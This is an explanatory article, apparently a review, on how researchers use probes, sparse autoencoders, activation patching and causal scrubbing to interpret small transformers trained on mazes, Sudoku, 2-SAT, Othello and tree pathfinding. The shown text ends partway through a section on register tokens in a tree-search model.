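# Interpreting transformers trained to solve mazes, Sudoku and Boolean satisfiability problems

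## What are these puzzles, and how does one look inside a model that solves them?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts, whereas ordinary testing looks only at its answers. One strand of the field studies transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, that are very small by current standards. Researchers train a transformer from scratch on one type of puzzle (finding a route through a maze, filling in a Sudoku grid, or deciding whether a logical formula can be true) and then examine how it gets its answers. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied maze solvers with about 19 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

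### Three puzzles, written as tokens

A transformer reads and writes tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary, so a puzzle first has to become a sequence.

Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, released the software that the maze studies share. A maze here is a square grid in which some neighbouring cells connect and walls separate the rest. The library's depth-first generator links all the cells without making a loop, so exactly one path joins any two of them. A maze of four cells needs three connections, and a semicolon closes each one:

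`(0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; (1,1) ↔ (1,0) ; (0,1) ↔ (1,1) ;`

The start and target come next, for example (0,0) and (1,0), followed by a marker that opens the path. The correct continuation is (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0). The library shuffles the list of connections, and each cell has its own token. Only the connections in the input show that (0,0) and (0,1) are neighbours, so the model has to learn the geometry of the grid from examples.

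In Sudoku, each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box, and these 27 groups of cells are the grid's substructures. The candidate set of an empty cell is what its three substructures leave over:

cand(r, c) = {1, …, 9} \ (digits in row r ∪ digits in column c ∪ digits in the cell's box)

Suppose row 3 of a Sudoku grid holds 1, 2 and 3, column 5 holds 4, 5 and 6, and the box around the cell where they cross holds 7. That cell can take 8 or 9. Once an 8 is placed elsewhere in row 3, only 9 remains and the cell becomes a naked single. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) represents the move as the single token `R3C5=9`, one of 729 such tokens for 81 cells and 9 digits. The model trains on traces that list the clues, a marker that ends them, and then the placements in the order a conventional solver made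 them. The solver fills naked singles and hidden singles, where a digit has only one possible cell left in some row, column or box. When neither rule applies, it guesses a digit in the cell with the fewest candidates. One marker in the trace opens a guess and another records that it failed.

The third puzzle is Boolean satisfiability. A formula is a list of clauses, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a model on 2-SAT, the version with two literals per clause. A three-clause formula looks like this:

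`( x0 x1 ) ( ¬x0 x1 ) ( x0 ¬x1 ) :`

After the colon, the model must output one letter, *s* for satisfiable or *u* for unsatisfiable. Here the answer is *s*, because setting both variables to true satisfies every clause. Adding a fourth clause, `( ¬x0 ¬x1 )`, would change the answer to *u*. Fast algorithms can solve 2-SAT in time that grows polynomially with the formula's size. With three literals per clause, the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast on all large formulas.

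The same small formula illustrates the two classic solving techniques, constraint propagation and backtracking. If a solver first tries x0 = false, the first clause forces x1 to be true. This step is constraint propagation, which uses the values already fixed to rule out other possibilities. But the third clause now fails, because it requires x0 to be true or x1 to be false. The solver then backtracks by withdrawing its guess and trying x0 = true. The second clause now forces x1 to be true, and all the clauses are satisfied. In Sudoku, propagation means removing digits from a cell's set of candidates.

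The three formats differ in how much of this work they show. A Sudoku trace includes failed guesses, while a maze path contains only the finished route, without dead ends. The 2-SAT model outputs only whether the formula is satisfiable. Any exploring the maze and 2-SAT models do must therefore happen internally.

### The parts of a transformer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of transformers that much of this work builds on. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers: 128 of them in the 2-SAT model, 512 in the maze models and 576 in the Sudoku model. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output back in. For one layer, leaving out a rescaling step,

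x_mid = x + Σ_h Att_h(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

where each Att_h is one attention head and MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head's query and key weights (the QK circuit) determine which positions it draws on. Separately, its value and output weights (the OV circuit) determine what it takes from those positions and what it adds to the residual stream at the current position. In the models discussed here, information flows only forwards through the sequence, so the semicolon after a maze connection is the first token at which a head can gather both connected cells and the sign that the connection is complete.

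The MLP processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes that sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. Such a neuron can act as a detector that stays at zero until a particular combination of facts is present. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts those into probabilities.

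### Why the number of layers matters

In some computations, steps need the results of earlier steps. The length of the longest chain of such steps is the computation's serial depth. A transformer with eight layers runs all eight for every token it writes, whether the puzzle is easy or hard.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this by breaking a network down into elementary operations on one or two numbers and finding the longest chain of operations that does not pass through something readable, such as a written token. The length of this chain is the network's depth. Summing four numbers, for example, has depth two, because two pairs can be added in parallel before their sums are combined. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and a text of T tokens, depth grows in proportion to L(log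 T + log D), so adding layers increases it much more than lengthening the text. If the network passes a hidden state from token to token, the bound becomes (L + T) log D, and depth grows linearly with the length of the text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the definition and found that depth correlates strongly with layer count across openly available models.

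A transformer can gain extra steps of computation by writing. Each token it produces becomes input to the next pass, so the trace works as a scratchpad. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that constant-depth circuits can handle, if it answers at once. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can. A recurrent solver gains steps by looping instead, applying the same layers to its hidden state repeatedly before it answers.

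These statements are about inputs that keep growing, so they apply less directly to a puzzle of one fixed size. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a large enough lookup table can replace a long chain of steps. Five Boolean variables have only 32 possible assignments, few enough for a small network to test in parallel. Limited depth doesn't stop a small model from solving small puzzles in one pass, but it makes the model likely to use a different method from the step-by-step one in a textbook.

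### Reading the internal state

A linear probe is the simplest instrument. Kniazev and Fijalkow write it as

P(f = 1 | x) = σ(w_f · x + b_f)

Here x is the residual stream at some layer and position, f is a yes-or-no fact such as "row 3 already contains a 9", and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the direction w_f and the offset b_f until the formula predicts the fact as well as it can. The test must use different puzzles from the training. For example, Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their probes on 5,120 puzzles and evaluated them on another 1,280.

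High accuracy shows that the fact is present and that one weighted sum is enough to extract it. Heads and neurons also begin with weighted sums, so a later layer *could* extract the fact in the same way, but no probe can show whether any layer does. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, since the analyst may have tested for the wrong fact. One remedy is a more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard concern that such a probe may work out features the model never uses.

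A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) drop that requirement. The idea behind them is that a model packs more features into its residual stream than the stream has dimensions, so that the features overlap. An SAE rewrites the vector x as a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d

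loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. This is the common form, and variants change the penalty. Spies and colleagues gave their SAEs 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions in the stream. On average, about 21 of these features were active in one maze model and 28 in the other.

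The features come without labels, so someone has to match them to facts about the puzzle, and the match may not be one to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists known failures that include duplicated features, features that never activate, and features that change between training runs. Like a probe direction, an SAE feature may not influence the output.

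The logit lens shows which token the model would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer, by applying the unembedding to the residual stream after that layer. This takes little compute and shows when an answer forms, but it misses information stored in a form the unembedding can't read. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, used a corrected version called the tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear translation from each layer to the last. They also used direct logit attribution. Because the residual stream is a sum, this method can split a logit into separate contributions from every head and every MLP layer. Like the logit lens, it measures only direct effects on the output, so a head that prepares information for a later head may score close to zero and still be essential.

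### Changing the internal state

To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with that information inside the model. Activation patching does this in three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes. Researchers run the model on one maze and save its internal vectors, then run it on a second maze that differs in a single connection. In the third run, they give the model the second maze again but overwrite one vector, at one layer and position, with the copy from the first run. If the model now writes the first maze's route, that vector was enough to carry the difference between the mazes. Researchers usually repeat this across many layers and positions.

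*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) covers the subtleties of interpreting such results, including the choice of what to measure. If an edit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the component is unimportant when a second component holds the same information. An edit that does change the output is convincing evidence when it produces the specific answer it should, since a clumsy edit can change the output simply by breaking the model.

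Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes replacing the component's value with zero, its average, random values, or its value on another input. The average is often safer than zero, because later layers may never receive a zero in normal operation. Spies and colleagues, for example, replaced a head's output with its mean over 500 mazes that lacked a given connection, which removed only the head's information about that connection. A drop in performance shows that the model depends on the component, but not what the component computes.

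### Why puzzles, and where the method began

All of these instruments need something to compare against, and puzzles provide it. For millions of examples, a short program can list the walls of a maze or the candidates for every Sudoku cell at any point in a trace. Nobody can write such a program for the "state" of a newspaper article. Each task also has well-understood algorithms, which give the analyst definite hypotheses about the model's method. Palumbo and colleagues take this kind of comparison furthest. They write their interpretation of the 2-SAT model as a readable program and check it against the network stage by stage. One kind of check tests whether the network's internal state, translated into symbols, equals the program's. Another puts the program's result into the network and tests whether the network still gives the same answer. The share of inputs on which a check fails serves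 as an error rate for the interpretation.

One drawback of knowing the task well, though, is that the analyst tends to look for the representation a person would use. The study that started this line of work encountered this problem.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal next moves in Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Its training data contained only lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained copy. Memorisation doesn't explain this accuracy, because a second model, trained without the quarter of games that start with one particular move of the four possible, still erred only 0.02% of the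 time on those games.

To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal vectors. Non-linear probes had an error of 1.7% at the best layer. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for probes on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the internal vectors until the non-linear probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, and the model's predictions shifted to the moves that were legal on the altered board.

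Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. Linear probe accuracy rose from at most about 75% to 99.6%, which showed that the model represented the board linearly in these terms. The earlier linear probes did worse because the players alternate, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. This is an exclusive-or of two facts, which no weighted sum of them can compute. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures from a separate measurement, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on the game all learn the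 board layout.

The linear form also made the model's internal board easy to edit. To turn a "yours" disc into a "mine" disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 wrong or missing moves per position without the edit and 0.10 with it, about as good as the 0.12 that Li and colleagues achieved with a more elaborate procedure. Kniazev and Fijalkow later applied the same method to Sudoku, using a probe to find the information and an edit along the probe's direction to test whether the model uses it.

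Part of the computation remains unexplained even in Othello. Updating the board one move at a time would take up to 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers, so it must compute the board some other way. Nanda and colleagues found a second set of linear directions that mark the discs flipped by the latest move, which is a clue but not a full mechanism. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often settles on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer, before the full board becomes readable. Perhaps a cruder rule suffices once most squares are full. Yet editing the model's internal board still redirected its predictions in those late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use that board alongside an unidentified shortcut.

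## What does a maze-solving transformer store about its maze, and does it use it?

Unlike the Othello model, which always plays on the same 64 squares, a maze solver gets a new set of walls with every prompt, so it must build any map it has while reading the list of connections. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for such a map in two models. The larger, jirpy, has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, and was trained on mazes with forks. The smaller, hallway, has 6 layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and was trained only on mazes without forks, where the only decision is which way to start.

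Of the paths that jirpy generated for 256 unseen 6×6 mazes, 82.4% were exactly right. While 99.2% reached the target, only 84.0% stayed on open connections, so at least 15% reached the target by going through a wall. On 7×7 mazes, which are larger than the densely connected grids in jirpy's training data, 98.4% of paths reached the target but only 29.7% stayed on open connections. Most of jirpy's errors are therefore wall crossings, which raises the question of how well the model represents walls.

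### Reading the walls from one vector

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained four linear probes for each cell, one per side, at every layer. A probe p takes the residual stream R at the marker that opens the path, the last token before the model starts to write, and reports a wall when

R · p(x, y, side) > 0.5

The marker is the same token in every prompt, so any information about walls that a probe detects there must have arrived through attention.

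In jirpy, the probes were most accurate at layer 2 and became less accurate in later layers. Among other models that solved mazes well and had probe accuracy above 90%, the best probes were at layer 2 in four out of five cases and at layer 3 in the rest. In models that solved mazes badly, probe accuracy never exceeded 80%.

In a fully linked 6×6 maze, answering "wall" on the outside and "open" everywhere else would already be right 65% of the time, because the outer walls are always there and more than half of the inner sites are open. Anything above 90% is well beyond that baseline. However, a 6×6 maze takes 144 probes, so even at 95% accuracy about seven of them would be wrong in each maze.

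The tuned lens, which estimates the model's next-token choice at intermediate layers, points to the same depth. From layer 2 onwards, cells directly connected to the current one gain probability relative to adjacent cells that are walled off from it. This suggests that the walls, or something correlated with them, have begun to influence the prediction by then.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also ran the probes on saved copies of the models from different points in training. Jirpy's map and its maze solving improved fastest in the same periods, while hallway never developed a clear linear map. In a poster on the project, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues conclude that world models don't form in transformers that only need to follow paths. This is plausible, since following a corridor requires only local information, but two models are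 weak evidence for it. Jirpy is also eight times larger than hallway and twice as deep, and it learned only from the path tokens, whereas hallway learned to predict the whole sequence. Any of these differences could have affected whether a map formed. In the wider set of trained models, some solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read, although the very best all had one.

### Neighbours in the embeddings and in attention

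The trained embeddings contain some spatial information even before the first layer runs. Those of nearby cells lie closer together than those of distant cells, at least over short distances. This probably comes from the listed connections, which always join neighbours. Because a cell's embedding is the same in every maze, it can reflect which cells are adjacent on the grid but not whether a wall separates them in a particular maze.

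Ivanitskiy and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find heads that push the output towards the correct next cell, then examined which tokens those heads attend to. One head in the last layer of the hallway model (layer 5, head 3, counting from zero), which they named an adjacency head, puts most of its attention on cells one open step from the current position. Over 200 examples, a little of its attention also went to cells three, five or more steps away by the open route. Neighbouring cells separated by a wall are always an odd number of open steps apart, so the head seems to attend slightly to neighbours that the walls cut off.

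Other heads seem to play a supporting role. One in the same layer attends to earlier mentions of the current cell. Another, in layer 1, attends to the marker that closes the target's description, perhaps as the first half of a mechanism that retrieves the target.

The probes found the wall map in jirpy, but the adjacency head is in hallway, which has no clear linear map, so the two findings together don't show that the head reads the map. The later published version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), describes the evidence for adjacency heads as preliminary, and the poster lists as an open question whether any of these structures play a causal role. Spies and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, write that the earlier work struggled to intervene on the features found by linear probing and isolated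 no causal ones, so at that point researchers could read a map in a maze solver but had no evidence that the model used it.

### How the first layer gathers a connection

Spies and colleagues instead started with the components that might build a map, and used two new models. Both have six layers and differ mainly in how they represent the order of tokens. Stan learns a vector for each position in the sequence and adds it to the token's embedding. Terry uses rotary positions, which leave the embedding unchanged and rotate each head's queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Each was the best model of its type in a large sweep, with Stan solving 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. The models trained on complete 5×5 mazes and sparse 6×6 ones, all placed inside a 7×7 grid so that the models saw every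 cell token of the larger grid.

Each connection takes up four tokens and ends in a semicolon, with its two cells one and three tokens before it. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolons to those positions.

If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three heads attends more to cells of one colour, a second attends more to cells of the other colour, and the third mostly supplements the second. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so two heads can collect both ends of each connection, whichever order the prompt lists them in.

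The weights show where this behaviour comes from. At the first layer, Stan's residual stream is just a token embedding t plus a position embedding p. Leaving out rescaling, the match between a semicolon at place i and a cell c at place j is

(t_semicolon + p_i)ᵀ M (t_c + p_j)

where M combines the head's query and key weights. Multiplying this out gives one term that depends only on the cell, t_semicolonᵀ M t_c, and one that depends only on the two places, p_iᵀ M p_j, along with two mixed terms. Spies and colleagues calculated the first two. The cell term reproduces the chessboard pattern, and the position term has a band of high values at every fourth place, which probably accounts for the focus on one and three tokens back. The heads' output weights follow the same chessboard division, so each head writes strongly for the cells it prefers.

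Terry's heads are harder to describe. They show some preference for one colour or the other, but only within patches of the grid, and several heads contribute to the same connection.

After about the hundredth token, Stan's heads switch from attending one and three tokens back to attending five and seven back, where the cells of the *previous* connection are. A complete 5×5 maze has 24 connections, which take up 96 tokens. The switch comes just after that, so Stan may never have learned usable position vectors for the rest of a longer list, which bears on its later failures.

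### One feature per connection, or two

If the first layer gathers connections at the semicolons, its output there should contain a representation of each connection. To look for these representations, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream right after the first layer. They checked the autoencoders' quality by replacing the original vectors with the reconstructions, which left both models' average error unchanged. This is a meaningful test for Stan, because replacing the vectors with zeros raised its error from 6.35 to 8.61. The test is weaker for Terry, whose error rose only from 8.18 to 8.52 when the vectors were replaced with zeros.

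Spies and colleagues first tried to match features to connections by comparing the features active in a maze with those active in the same maze minus one connection. This worked for some connections but not others, partly because removing a connection can change the solution, which also changes features related to the path. They then used decision trees, classifiers that apply a short series of tests, such as whether feature 250 is above a certain threshold. For each connection, they trained a tree on the feature values at the relevant semicolon in 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. The tests in the trained tree show which features matter for identifying that connection.

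In Terry, one feature per connection was enough for almost perfect accuracy. In Stan, two were needed: one specific to the connection, and feature 1422, which appeared for every connection and seems to mark semicolons in general. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same two-part code, so it isn't an accident of one autoencoder training run. Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan separates position from content imperfectly because its position vectors share the residual stream with everything else. The contrast with Terry fits this explanation, but the two models have different numbers of heads, so comparing them can't establish it.

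Terry has cleaner features than Stan even though its attention heads divide the work less cleanly, so a clean division of labour among heads apparently isn't necessary for a clean representation.

The heads and the features came from independent analyses, so agreement between them is worth something. Spies and colleagues built a predicted vector for each connection from the weights alone, by adding up what Stan's three heads would write for its two cells:

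v = Σ_h Σ_c a(h, c) · W_OV(h) · t_c

Here a(h, c) is the attention that head h gives to cell c, averaged over 100 examples, and W_OV(h) combines the head's value and output weights. These vectors matched the autoencoder's features very well once the comparison included both parts of Stan's code, with the general feature subtracted at a weight of 0.6. The researchers chose that weight to maximise the match, which makes the result look somewhat better, but a single number shared by all connections allows little overfitting.

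A second test avoids the tuning by ablating one head's information about a connection at a time. In Stan, this changed the connection's own feature, and the affected features followed the same chessboard division as the heads. In Terry, the ablations also had effects, but they followed no clear pattern.

This explains the connection features but leaves many others unexplained. A 7×7 grid has only 84 possible connections, a small fraction of the number of features in each autoencoder. The most common kind of feature in both models is more spread out and harder to interpret.

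### Adding and removing connections

Spies and colleagues tested whether the models use the connection features by changing them in the middle of a run. They converted the first layer's output into autoencoder features, set one connection's feature to a high value or to zero at every semicolon, converted the result back and ran the other five layers on it. An edit was successful if the model's path fit the altered maze. They tried 200 examples for each connection feature and counted only mazes the model had solved correctly before the edit.

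In one example, switching on Terry's feature for the connection between (1,2) and (1,3) changed the path as though the prompt had contained that connection. The 2023 study lacked such causal evidence. Using a fixed value of 10 for every feature was mostly less effective than using a value close to the highest that the feature normally reaches.

Adding a connection to Stan's map worked in 35% of cases, whereas adding it to the prompt would always have failed, because Stan can't solve mazes with more connections than those in its training data. In a maze that already links every cell, an extra connection also creates a loop, and the training mazes had no loops. So Stan's later layers could, at least sometimes, use an extra connection that couldn't be supplied through the input. The two-part code may have helped, because every real semicolon already has the general feature and an edit needs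 to add only the specific one.

Spies and colleagues report that adding connections worked more consistently than removing them. They suggest that transformers may rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

Every removal failed in Stan, for a reason unrelated to the features. Each test gave the model a maze with one extra connection and then switched that connection off. The extra connection made the input longer than Stan could handle, so Stan failed before the edit could have any effect. Its results therefore aren't evidence about removal, and the comparison relies on Terry.

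Even in Terry, adding a connection is a much larger intervention than removing one. A connection that isn't in the prompt has no semicolon of its own, so adding it means switching its feature on at every semicolon, of which there are 24 in a complete 5×5 maze. Removing a connection that is in the prompt in effect changes its feature at only one semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero at the others.

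Removing a connection is also harder than adding one. The edit erases the connection from its semicolon but leaves both of its cell tokens in the prompt, and a later head could in principle link them again. If the model stores a second copy of the connection, erasing the first won't be enough, whereas a new connection needs only one copy to take effect. Either difference could produce the asymmetry even if the model has no particular preference for presence over absence. The comparison would be fairer if each connection were added at a single semicolon, or if removal also erased it from the cell tokens.

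### Why a probe can read a map and still fail to change it

In the 2023 study, probes decoded jirpy's walls accurately, but edits along the probe directions didn't work. Spies and colleagues attribute this to the two-part code. The earlier models used learned position embeddings, as Stan does. If such a model represents a connection with a specific part and a general part, a single probe direction is likely to mix them, so editing along it changes the general semicolon signal as well as the connection.

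This reflects a broader difference between reading a feature and writing it. Suppose an open connection adds (1, 1) to two coordinates of the residual stream, while an unrelated feature adds a varying amount to the second coordinate. The best probe for the connection ignores the noisy second coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0), and it reads the connection perfectly. But adding (1, 0) to the stream supplies only half of what the model would write, and it has no effect on a later head that depends on the second coordinate.

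An autoencoder learns separate weights for detecting a feature (W_e) and for reproducing the feature's contribution to the stream (W_d). Edits use W_d, which is trained to match the stream's actual contents. A simpler way to get a writing direction is to take the average vector with the connection present and subtract the average with it absent. In the example, the unrelated feature averages out and the difference is (1, 1).

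The location of the edit may also have mattered. The 2023 probes read the walls at the path marker, after attention had already collected them there. Spies and colleagues edited the semicolons, where the first layer assembles each connection. If later heads fetch connections directly from the semicolons, then editing the copy at the path marker would not change the route, even if the probe had found the right direction. Spies and colleagues don't report trying both methods on the same model, so the two-part code remains a plausible explanation, but nobody has separated its effect from that of location.

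*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) offers a clearer comparison. It studies a 48-layer transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. The input gives an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and the model predicts the next turn. Unlike a maze solver, the model never receives a list of connections, so the street plan, which is the same in every ride, has to be in its weights.

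Beckmann and colleagues obtained a direction for each intersection in two ways, by training a probe and by taking the difference of means. As readers of the taxi's current position they were almost equally good, with peak accuracies of 98.1% for the probe and 99.7% for the means. To compare them as tools for editing, the researchers chose an intersection X, where the taxi was, and another, T, so that both lay one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. At layer 11 they changed the residual stream h to

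h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. If the model uses its stored position, it should now make the move that is right from T.

With difference-in-means directions, it did so in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and none without an edit. Probe directions reached at most 59% at any layer tested. Both kinds of direction could therefore be used to read the information almost equally well, but difference-in-means directions were much more effective for changing it. This doesn't prove that jirpy's probes failed for the same reason, but it shows that a failed probe edit can be misleading evidence that a model ignores its map.

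### Position and longer mazes

Stan and Terry differ most when the input grows. In the sweep by Spies and colleagues, only transformers with rotary positions could solve any mazes with more connections than those they had trained on. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also mention in their poster that later models with relative positions did much better than the original ones on longer and shorter mazes. Learned positions are weak here because a model can't learn a useful vector for a position that never occurred in training. Stan's attention after token 100 seems to show this weakness.

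Still, the success of Stan's added connections shows that later layers' inability to handle a denser map can't fully explain the failure on longer prompts. Some of the failure comes from encoding the map from the prompt.

The numerical precision of a position code can matter as much as its type. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) describes maze solvers trained to predict several steps of a path instead of only the next one. When positions had only 16 bits of precision, these models couldn't memorise a training set of 100 mazes once the grids reached 25×25, presumably because coarse positions make cells on a large grid hard to tell apart. With 32 bits and a larger training set, accuracy on 30×30 mazes rose from 40% to 93.8%.

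Training tasks also affect how well transformers handle larger mazes. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), all the mazes sit on an 8×8 grid, and larger ones link more of its cells, so they contain no unfamiliar cell tokens. Transformers learned to write out a depth-first search, including dead ends. Those that also learned to output shortest paths did better on larger mazes than those trained on the search alone.

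Another option is to omit position codes, as in the recurrent model from *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025), which can therefore accept a maze of any size. It was trained on 39×39 mazes and paths of up to 100 steps. For longer paths, its developers moved the start to where the model's last prediction had ended and ran it again, which gave nearly perfect results on 39×39 mazes of any path length. Accuracy tapered off on 99×99 mazes, so removing the length limit on the input isn't enough to make larger mazes easy.

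None of these three studies gives an account of the internal map comparable to the one for Stan and Terry, and neither does *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026). In that benchmark, a plain transformer becomes less accurate as mazes grow, while a version with a spatial memory does far better on the same examples. The paper leaves probes and causal interventions on that memory to future work. Beyond Terry's one-feature code, researchers have largely not examined what rotary positions change inside a model that solves longer mazes.

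### A good map and a wrong turn

Jirpy's paths could cross walls for at least two reasons. Its map could be wrong at those points, or the model could fail to use a correct map. The 2023 results don't show which, because nobody checked whether jirpy crossed the same walls that the probes missed.

Beckmann and colleagues did separate them for the Manhattan model. In an earlier behavioural study, Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed the street map implied by this model's outputs. It was a tangle that included streets that don't exist, and they concluded that the model was far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann and colleagues found a much better map inside the model. For 99.4% of the intersection features, the logit lens recovered exactly the set of legal moves. When they inserted an intersection's feature and then fed the model a legal move, the correct next intersection's feature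 grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

The wrong turns mostly came from errors in how the model represented its position. It stores 4,516 intersection directions in its residual stream, with 90% of their variance in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions, so the directions overlap. The signal for the true position is usually the strongest. It weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were almost absent from training, and a wrong intersection can then become the most active. When that happens, the model favours a move that is legal at a different intersection. In the test that produced the tangled map, 8.5% of rides included an illegal move.

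If this diagnosis is right, strengthening the correct position should help without any change to the map. When Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction after every move, the share of rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The overlap does less harm than it might because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, so confusing two of them often has no visible effect. The model can also recover over the next few turns by using its record of earlier positions.

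The Manhattan model represents the bearing to its destination separately from its map. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the bearing, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

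## How does a transformer find a route through a tree or graph?

A map of the walls shows the legal moves from each cell, but a maze solver must also pick the move that leads to the target. A maze without loops is a tree, a graph in which exactly one path joins any two nodes. Several studies have examined the internals of small transformers that find paths in trees and more general graphs, and they describe in detail how a network can turn a list of connections into a route.

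The hard part of finding a route is choosing the right branch at a fork. The choice depends on where the branches end, perhaps many steps away, and a model that writes only the finished route has to make that choice before it writes the first step.

### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a model on binary trees, in which each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree, with the parent first in each, and then gives the goal (always a leaf) and the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 random trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The paper's counting formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, so memorisation can't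 explain this accuracy.

A node can have two children but at most one parent, so a search that climbs from the goal has only one path to follow. The model uses this upward search. In layer 1, the attention head copies each edge's parent to the position of its child. A linear probe at the child's position recovered the edge with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, with a maximum of 1) of 0.11 before the layer and 1.00 after it. The same head copies the goal to the final position, where the model will write the next node.

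From layer 2 onwards, the work passes to what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. Such a head finds the edge whose child is the node most recently added at the current position, and copies in that edge's parent:

[A][B] … [B] → [A]

Each layer adds one parent, so a model with L layers can climb L − 1 edges, or five for this six-layer model. The researchers call the procedure backward chaining, a term from older symbolic AI.

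They tested it with causal scrubbing, a form of patching that preserves only the information a hypothesis treats as relevant. If the hypothesis is right, the head in layer 3 contributes the node two edges above the goal and nothing else that matters. Its output should then be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that place, however much the trees differ elsewhere. The researchers made such swaps for every head and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

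recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Each L is a loss, a measure of the model's error, and L_random is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. Unlike an ablation, the swaps also test what the heads supply. For paths of up to five edges, close to 100% of the model's performance survived the swaps. On longer paths, the first four heads still passed this test, but swapping the last two made the model confidently wrong, so those two must do something else when the goal is far away.

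### An eight-step path in six layers

If the path is 1 → 2 → … → 9, with a side branch at vertex 1, a model at 1 with goal 9 should output 2. Layer 1 brings 9 to the final position, layer 2 adds 8, and each later layer adds the preceding vertex until the network ends at layer 6, which adds 4. A layer 8 would add 2, and a layer 9 would add 1 and so connect the chain to the current position. Backward chaining alone therefore needs nine layers for eight steps.

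The model compensates by climbing from several nodes at once. Later layers don't need the original contents of some positions in the prompt, such as the commas between edges or parent tokens that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Each one stores a node as a subgoal, and the deduction heads climb from that node just as they do from the real goal.

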